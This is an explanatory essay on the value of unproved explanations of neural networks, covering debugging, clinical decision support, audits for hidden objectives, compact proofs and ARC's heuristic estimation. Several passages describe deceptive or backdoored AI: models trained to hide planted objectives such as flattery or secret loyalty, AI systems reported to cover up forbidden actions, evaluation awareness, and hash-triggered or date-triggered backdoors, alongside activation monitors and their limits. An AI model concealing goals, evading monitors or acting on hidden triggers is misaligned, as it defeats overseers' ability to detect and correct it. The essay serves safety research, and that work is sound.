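If an unproved pixel map highlighted the mark in the corner of the pneumonia X-ray, a radiologist could check the map by covering the mark, running the network again and seeing whether the answer changed.

An unproved explanation can be treated as a hypothesis whose value depends on what people find when they test it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the study of neural networks to a natural science, where researchers make conjectures and try to refute them. They point out that people who study networks have an advantage over physicists because they can repeat experiments perfectly and change any value inside a network as precisely as they like, so a false hypothesis should be easy to expose.

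Suppose a share q of a tool's explanations lead to a true finding, each finding saves V hours of work, and each explanation takes c hours to check. If checking catches every false explanation, the tool is worth using whenever qV is greater than c. With q = 1/10, V = 40 and c = 1, an engineer spends ten hours checking ten explanations and saves 40. If she instead acts on all ten without checking, and each false one wastes L hours, she saves 40 hours but wastes 9L, so she loses time overall if L is more than about 4.4.

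The tool also has to outperform the alternatives. If ten hours of ordinary testing would have found the same fault, the explanations added nothing. The most informative studies therefore compare how well people or AI agents perform with and without explanations.

### Explanations as scientific leads

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding what it models. Suppose a network predicts from a molecule's structure whether it will kill a bacterium, and an explanation attributes a high score to a certain ring of atoms. A chemist can test molecules that contain the ring. If they kill the bacterium, she has learned something about antibiotics, even if the explanation misdescribed the network.

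*Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning* (Wong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that were trained on about 39,000 compounds and used to score 12 million more. The researchers searched for the parts of molecules that accounted for high scores, then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the groups identified from these explanations, and one group included a compound that reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

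Oh draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, rather than the model's opacity, often limits our understanding. A simplified explanation can therefore contribute to knowledge, as long as people treat it as an approximation and test what it suggests. Oh applies the argument only to predictive models in science and excludes generative models such as chatbots.

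Oh's defence applies only when someone tests the explanation before relying on it, as happens in a laboratory. A bank customer who is told that her income was the main reason for a refusal gets no such test, so the defence does not cover her.

### Trusting a treatment before understanding it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on such drugs because of evidence that patients who take them do better. London argues that we should judge medical AI in the same way, by carefully testing its accuracy in a specific use, and that demanding an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate system over a more accurate one.

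A plausible mechanism has also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so for years doctors tried to prevent it with drugs that suppressed them. The harm became clear only when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

This comparison is a better argument for opaque systems than for explanations. If trials can justify using a network that nobody understands, they can do so without an explanation. But trials can also test explanations, by measuring whether people who receive them make better decisions.

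A critic can answer that networks are less reliable than drugs when the setting changes. Aspirin acts on much the same chemistry in every hospital, but a network may rely on a scanner mark that exists in only one, and a trial in that hospital would not reveal the problem. London's standard therefore requires new evidence whenever the setting changes, and an explanation may help people notice which changes matter.

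### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

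She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A rule list that fits in one sentence was about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

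COMPAS also illustrates the harm a false explanation can do. Journalists fitted a simple formula to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that their formula assumed too simple a relationship between age and score. If the real relationship is curved, the formula could show an effect of race that isn't in the tool. If the model had been readable, both sides could have checked directly whether it used race.

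One reply is that Rudin's examples come from tables. A photograph has no meaningful entries to put in a rule list, so readable models of images need another design. Rudin and her colleagues built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that changes a person would hardly notice, such as image compression, can alter which parts such a network treats as similar. Someone who reads the network's comparisons may therefore misunderstand it too.

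People do not always benefit from a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a readable model with only a few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following them when they should have. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

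These results do not support post-hoc explanations, which give people just as much to look at and may also be false. Rudin's case is strong for tabular data. If a readable model is equally accurate, a court or a bank has no good reason to accept the extra doubt that comes with an opaque one. Her argument is less helpful where no readable model performs well, because the choice is then between an opaque model with explanations and one without.

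### Finding faults in image classifiers

The best-known successes of unproved explanations are in debugging. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses well. Pixel maps highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised those horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

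The pneumonia example also has a real counterpart in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from one system and about 1% of those from the other. On new images from the same hospitals, the network gave a random pneumonia case a higher score than a random case without pneumonia 93% of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure dropped to 82%. Another network could identify almost perfectly which of the first two systems an X-ray came from, and heat maps showed that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image.

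The test at a third hospital revealed the failure without any explanation. The heat maps were useful because they helped the researchers find a likely reason, and an engineer who knows the reason can crop or cover the markers.

Successes like these are hard to weigh because people rarely publish the cases in which a map did not help. Controlled tests avoid this problem by planting a fault. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of its predictions rose from 12 to 25.

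Almost half of those students had already suspected the snow. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests the harder case, where the user does not know what to look for. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to depend on an artificial signal, such as a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They tried three kinds of explanation, including pixel maps. None reliably exposed a signal the user did not already suspect, and the blur was especially hard to find. Pixel maps also sometimes pointed to a signal the network did not use.

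People may not use the maps much anyway. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 participants decided whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale. They judged mainly by whether the predicted breeds were right, and the explanations did not reliably help them reject the faulty classifiers.

There is good evidence that an explanation can help someone locate a visible fault and confirm it by experiment, but poor evidence for using explanations as a screening test.

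### People who decide with AI advice

A doctor who receives a diagnosis with a heat map usually cannot run an experiment before treating the patient. The explanation is useful to her if it helps her tell good advice from bad.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own they were right 73% of the time. The table shows how AI advice changed that figure, in percentage points:

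| AI advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model gave systematically bad advice, for example by diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness, so an attentive clinician had a reason to reject the advice. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by nine points when they saw these explanations. That was about two points better than with the biased model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

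In other experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Galinkin also cites a study in which data scientists relied too heavily on tools such as SHAP, and concludes that using current explanation methods may be worse than using none.

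Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support a milder version of this view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw predictions with explanations performed no better than people who saw only the predictions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

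An average near zero can hide cases in which explanations help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people ignore an explanation when reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Anyone can see whether a route drawn on a maze crosses a wall. A heat map on an X-ray shows where the network responded, but a doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right.

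The form of the explanation also matters. Galinkin describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident, without changing what the reviews meant to a human reader. LIME and integrated gradients didn't help them, but a simple weighted list of words that approximated the whole model did. Although that list was also unproved, people could apply what they learned from it to the next review.

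The evidence that explanations improve the accuracy of decisions about individual people is poor. Explanations may have other purposes, such as letting someone contest a decision, but these require the explanation to be true. An increase in trust does not show that it is true.

### Hunting for a planted objective

Nobody can verify a large language model or replace it with an equally capable one that people can read, so researchers have tested whether explanations of its internals help investigators find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes.

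Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that could study its internals and search its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is some evidence that explanations of a model's internals are useful, but only four teams took part, and the successful ones also had the training data.

AI agents can repeat the same investigation many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Access to the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were both important to success. The agents read the internals with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations (its internal values) into components that people can label.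 Later work suggests that the two tools overlapped. The autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the documents that had planted the objective, so it may have worked largely as another way to search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove that dependence. Their tool uses two copies of the language model. One turns the activations at a given word into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward them for being true.

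Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool but no access to the training data uncovered the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. But when agents could search the documents used to plant the objective, search alone worked well and adding the new tool did not improve the results.

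One model with one planted objective may be unrepresentative. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58%. That tool used a second AI system to write many opening passages for the model to continue, and did not look inside the model.

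Tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. One method, which pushed the activations towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping, because the agent rarely used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

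### Explaining faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to read than natural ones, since researchers create them with brief extra training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a function that generated random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

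The researchers then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, including the sparse autoencoder and the tool that writes texts. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers tried different models, different agents and an overnight search for better settings.

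The tools changed the agents' answers, but the improvements and the new mistakes cancelled out. The texts usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Several of the researchers had helped develop these tools, so hostility to the approach does not explain the result. The result has a narrow scope, though. An investigator with access to the model could make the edit and see what happened, and would use an explanation mainly to decide which edit to try.

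An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the question contained any clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Although unproved, the explanations led to a fault that people could confirm by reading the data.

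The same texts often contain invented details, such as phrases that do not appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby words. They advise confirming any finding with another method.

Explanations are harder to confirm when they describe something that leaves no trace in the model's output. On a standard set of programming problems, the explanations indicated in 26% of cases that the model was treating the problem as a test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Because nobody can check this directly, the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. This suggests that a higher rate reflects more awareness of being tested, but it does not show how often the model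 was aware.

### From full understanding to monitoring

Two leading research groups have scaled back their hopes of fully explaining language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Neel Nanda, one of its authors, no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to interviewer Robert Wiblin.

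Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misconduct by reading what they write. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

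Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models now use tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can still be useful as an additional check, even if it misses a lot, provided that people investigate its alarms and do not treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. Unproved explanations have led investigators to real faults, but in controlled comparisons they have often added little to methods that take less work. The record is better in debugging and laboratory science, where someone tests the suggested cause before relying on it. It is worst where a busy person must accept or reject a single decision with no quick way to check the reason given.

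## Is there a middle way between proof and informal explanation?

A verifier can prove a property of a neural network without anyone understanding how the network works, and research into how networks work rarely includes proofs. Some researchers try to combine proof and explanation, either by using an explanation to shorten a proof or by replacing the proof with a calculated estimate that they can revise.

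### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention unit, no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The goal was to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all inputs, a much broader claim than robustness around a single input.

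The most direct way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every input. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and a list of ten numbers would have 69 billion times as many possible inputs as a list of four.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues studied the model's weights. They found that the attention unit gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. For example, if the two largest numbers are 60 and 59, 60 gets about 77% of their combined weight. They also found that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

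The attention unit's output is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so a proof does not have to check every mixture of numbers. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on the input (5, 20, 60, 12) if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as (5, 5, 60, 12) and (20, 20, 60, 12). The simpler inputs have the same maximum and the same last number, and use at most one other value. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

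An even shorter proof treats all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assumes that the most troublesome member is present. Any input that a proof cannot settle counts as an error. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Values left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Use the weighted average | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
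| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The third column measures how much about the network each proof leaves unexplained. Running the network on every input explains nothing, so it leaves 64 scores unexplained, one per possible answer, for each of 16.8 million inputs. Proofs that use more understanding of the network are shorter but prove less.

Part of the loss comes from bounding connected quantities separately, as interval bounds do. Suppose a margin is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −1 and 1. The sum is z, which is at least −1. But bounding the two parts separately gives minimums of 0 and −11, so the bound on the sum is −11. We can fix this by moving the second part's average over z, which is −10y, into the first part. The first part becomes 0 and the second becomes z, so the bound is −1. Without this correction, the shortest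 proof in the table would establish an accuracy of only 34.9%.

Other losses can't be fixed this way. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple pattern plus a small remainder. Nobody knows a simple rule for how the remainders combine, so a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof was useless.

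The tightness of a bound can also indicate how good the explanation behind it is. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds on networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations from other methods, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. So far the test has mostly confirmed what people already knew. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, and their networks lack the ReLU layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer.

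### Why proof may be too strict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded this work. Drawing on it, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, however well people understand the networks.

A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must use the worst-case value of each term. Larger networks have more of these terms.

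The other reason is that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of the known digits of π, and mathematicians expect this to continue forever, but nobody has proved it. Neural networks present a similar difficulty. Suppose one unit in an image classifier detects small curves and passes its result to a later unit that detects larger ones. To prove how the later unit behaves, we would have to show that no other units cancel the signal. People who study networks assume that no units do this until someone finds one that does.

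ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic. To build a heuristic explanation, we start by assuming no structure, add whatever structure someone has pointed out, and calculate a best guess. For example, we treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. If someone discovered a pattern in the digits, we would revise the estimate, whereas a proof never needs such revision.

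ARC tried this on the network that picks the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the proof that established 95.3%, but it estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' bounds. Unlike a proved bound, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

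ARC measures how much a heuristic explanation explains by adding up surprise, in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling one coin toss is worth 1 bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts that must happen to be true for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given those facts.

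ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 inputs. Without an explanation, each result carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three times out of four, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, and the total is about 107.25 bits.

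Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Wherever an original input enters one half directly, it enters the other half through a NOT. At every later position, either both halves have a NOT or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so noticing the pattern takes 15 bits.

The two halves therefore tend to disagree. They start with exactly opposite values, a correlation of −1. When opposite values enter an AND in one half and an OR in the other, the results are still opposite. When they enter two gates of the same type, the results agree half the time on average. Assuming the gates were chosen at random, the correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers, to −0.125 for the values reaching the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits, and the total falls only to about 107.17.

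Finally, every AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other half. This takes 7 more bits, one per pair, and completes the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so one half is the negation of the other, and one of them is always true.

| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
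| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it, so there is no further pattern to find. In general, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, in bits, that produced the behaviour. By this standard, a list of facts can be a complete explanation of a network that has only memorised them.

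The third row also shows that partial progress can mislead. Someone who had found the final OR and all 15 NOT pairs would still estimate that the circuit returns FALSE for about 22% of inputs, although it never does. The total had barely changed, so they would have little reason to expect that seven more observations would give the correct answer.

### Competing with random sampling

As a practical test, ARC now asks whether an estimate is more accurate than random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each true for one input in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and get 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs,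 while sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC conjectures that structure can always make up for a lack of samples. Its matching sampling principle concerns the average output of a network over random inputs. It states that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights, such that the estimator takes no longer than N runs of the network and satisfies, on average,

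(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from N random samples. In a full statement of the principle, the estimator must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples. Suppose the structure found so far suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. A mechanistic estimator may count those 100 results, but it must still assume an average of 0 for the inputs it has not checked. ARC believes that if the network returns 1 nearly everywhere, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should be given that explanation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is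 not yet a precise mathematical statement.

These explanations are written for the estimator. They may be as large as the network itself and just as hard for a person to understand, so a doctor or a loan officer could not use them to learn why a network gave a particular answer.

### Estimates for random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed that an estimator can beat sampling on untrained networks. The task is to estimate the average output of a layered ReLU network with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

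The two-ReLU network from the earlier examples shows the idea. Its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs come from a standard bell curve, each sum follows a bell curve with variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of its ReLU as 1/√π. The average output is therefore 2/√π, or about 1.13. Estimating this average by sampling would take nearly 14,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

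In a deeper network, the outputs of the first ReLUs no longer follow a bell curve, so the next layer needs a fuller description of them. Wu and colleagues use cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages, variances and covariances. All later cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The estimator approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K. This resembles bound propagation, except that it carries forward a likely distribution instead of worst-case limits.

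The method suits wide networks because each unit adds up many small contributions, and such sums approximately follow a bell curve. With n units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs, but experiments with ReLUs gave similar results. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the estimator's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same number of operations.

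The estimator did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last ReLU so that each output became the probability that some value exceeded 3. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was still under 30% of the true value at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million.

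Rare events are ARC's main reason for this research. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger the failure, but it would become common when that year arrived. An estimator that worked on trained networks might reveal this risk in advance, and developers could then train the model to avoid the failure.

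The estimator does not yet work on trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the estimator ignores strong relationships that training can create among particular groups of units. For example, suppose a and b are fair coin tosses recorded as 0 or 1, and c is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these values are independent, so an estimator that tracked only averages and covariances would give a one-in-eight chance that all three are 1, even though this can never happen. Tracking the third cumulant would correct the mistake, but a trained network may contain similar relationships among dozens of units, and there are too many possible groups to track them all.

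Depth is also a problem. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the estimator did worse than sampling. The comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, but the current program often takes longer to run than sampling.

In 2026 ARC launched a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimators on random networks with eight hidden layers. Its partner, AIcrowd, published rules that allow each entry about as much computation as 33,000 runs of the network. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest is a fair test of ARC's belief that the best method will not use sampling at all.

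### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. One group of these networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters. ARC built an ideal version by hand, with one unit that computes ReLU(b − a) and another that computes ReLU(a − b) for a list a, b. Subtracting one unit's output from the other's gives the first position a score of b − a and the second a score of a − b, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score. The trained network does almost the same, but in some cases its weights on a and b differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are nearly equal.

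ARC used the weights to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them from two pairs of numbers that had to match to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find the network, so it regards the network as fully understood.

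For lists of three numbers, the network has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC believes it more or less understands this one too, and its estimates roughly match sampling. The network for lists of ten has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far with one position left out, but got stuck on the other 11. Those have denser connections, and small errors in the description of one unit affect the next. ARC says that estimating this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

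Running the network on random lists measures the same accuracy in moments. The estimator is meant for questions that can't be answered by sampling, but it is hard to trust on those questions while it fails on an easy one. The network is also about 300,000 times smaller than GPT-2.

### Proving that a mechanism holds on nearby inputs

Another compromise is to prove a narrower claim. Transformer researchers usually identify a mechanism, such as an attention unit that attends to an earlier copy of a repeated word, by observing it on individual prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to check whether the mechanism persists when all the numbers that represent the words change slightly.

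One of their certificates guarantees that an attention unit gives the most weight to the same word throughout the perturbation set. Suppose the bounds on its weights for three words are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3 and the first word always gets the most weight. The new method keeps this connection between the weights, which ordinary bound propagation loses.

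Earlier researchers had identified two attention units in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. On the unaltered sentences, the first unit attended to the expected word in all 60 cases and the second in 36. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, they certified the first unit's behaviour in all 60 sentences and the second's in only one. At 0.002, they could not certify either unit on any sentence. The original label may be correct for both units, but it describes the first much more reliably than the second.

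The method can also check the final output of the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In 45 of 50 cases, it certified that changes of up to 0.002 would leave the model's top choice for the next token ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens, taking about 18 seconds per case. When the top choice was compared with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the method succeeded in 20 of 50 cases.

These changes are tiny. According to Zhang and colleagues, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the perturbation set contains no sentence with even one word changed. The results for GPT-2's output are also weaker than strict proofs, because the method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation and estimates the error from samples. It adds an allowance of twice the estimated error. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the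 true error could still be larger than the allowance. The first-layer results do not depend on this step.

Larger models remain difficult to check. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, checking attention in just the second layer took about 45 minutes per input, and 41% of the checks succeeded.

### What a revisable estimate can miss

Critics can object that a heuristic explanation is most likely to fail where failure matters most, because it relies on the assumption that whatever nobody has noticed does not exist. In ARC's example of three rare conditions, suppose an unnoticed common cause makes all three hold together for one input in a billion. Each condition would still appear about once in a million inputs, and three million test runs would almost certainly never show all three together. The estimate of 1 in 10¹⁸ would be a billion times too low.

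An attacker could create such a structure deliberately. Suppose a supplier builds a network that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled summary that looks random, equals one particular 256-bit value. An estimator that treats the hash as random would put the chance of misbehaviour at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. That estimate is good for random inputs, but a supplier who kept an input that produces the chosen value can trigger the misbehaviour at will. A sound verifier would probably run out of time on this network and return "unknown", which is less misleading than the estimate, though less reassuring.

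ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it records each structure as training creates it. This could help a developer who trains a network honestly and wants to know what training has produced, but not a customer who receives the network and the explanation from a dishonest supplier. With an ordinary proof, the customer can check the certificate without trusting whoever produced it. ARC does not require that the estimator be able to check the explanation. It argues that a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness in training is enough, and that checking could multiply the running time by the number of parameters.

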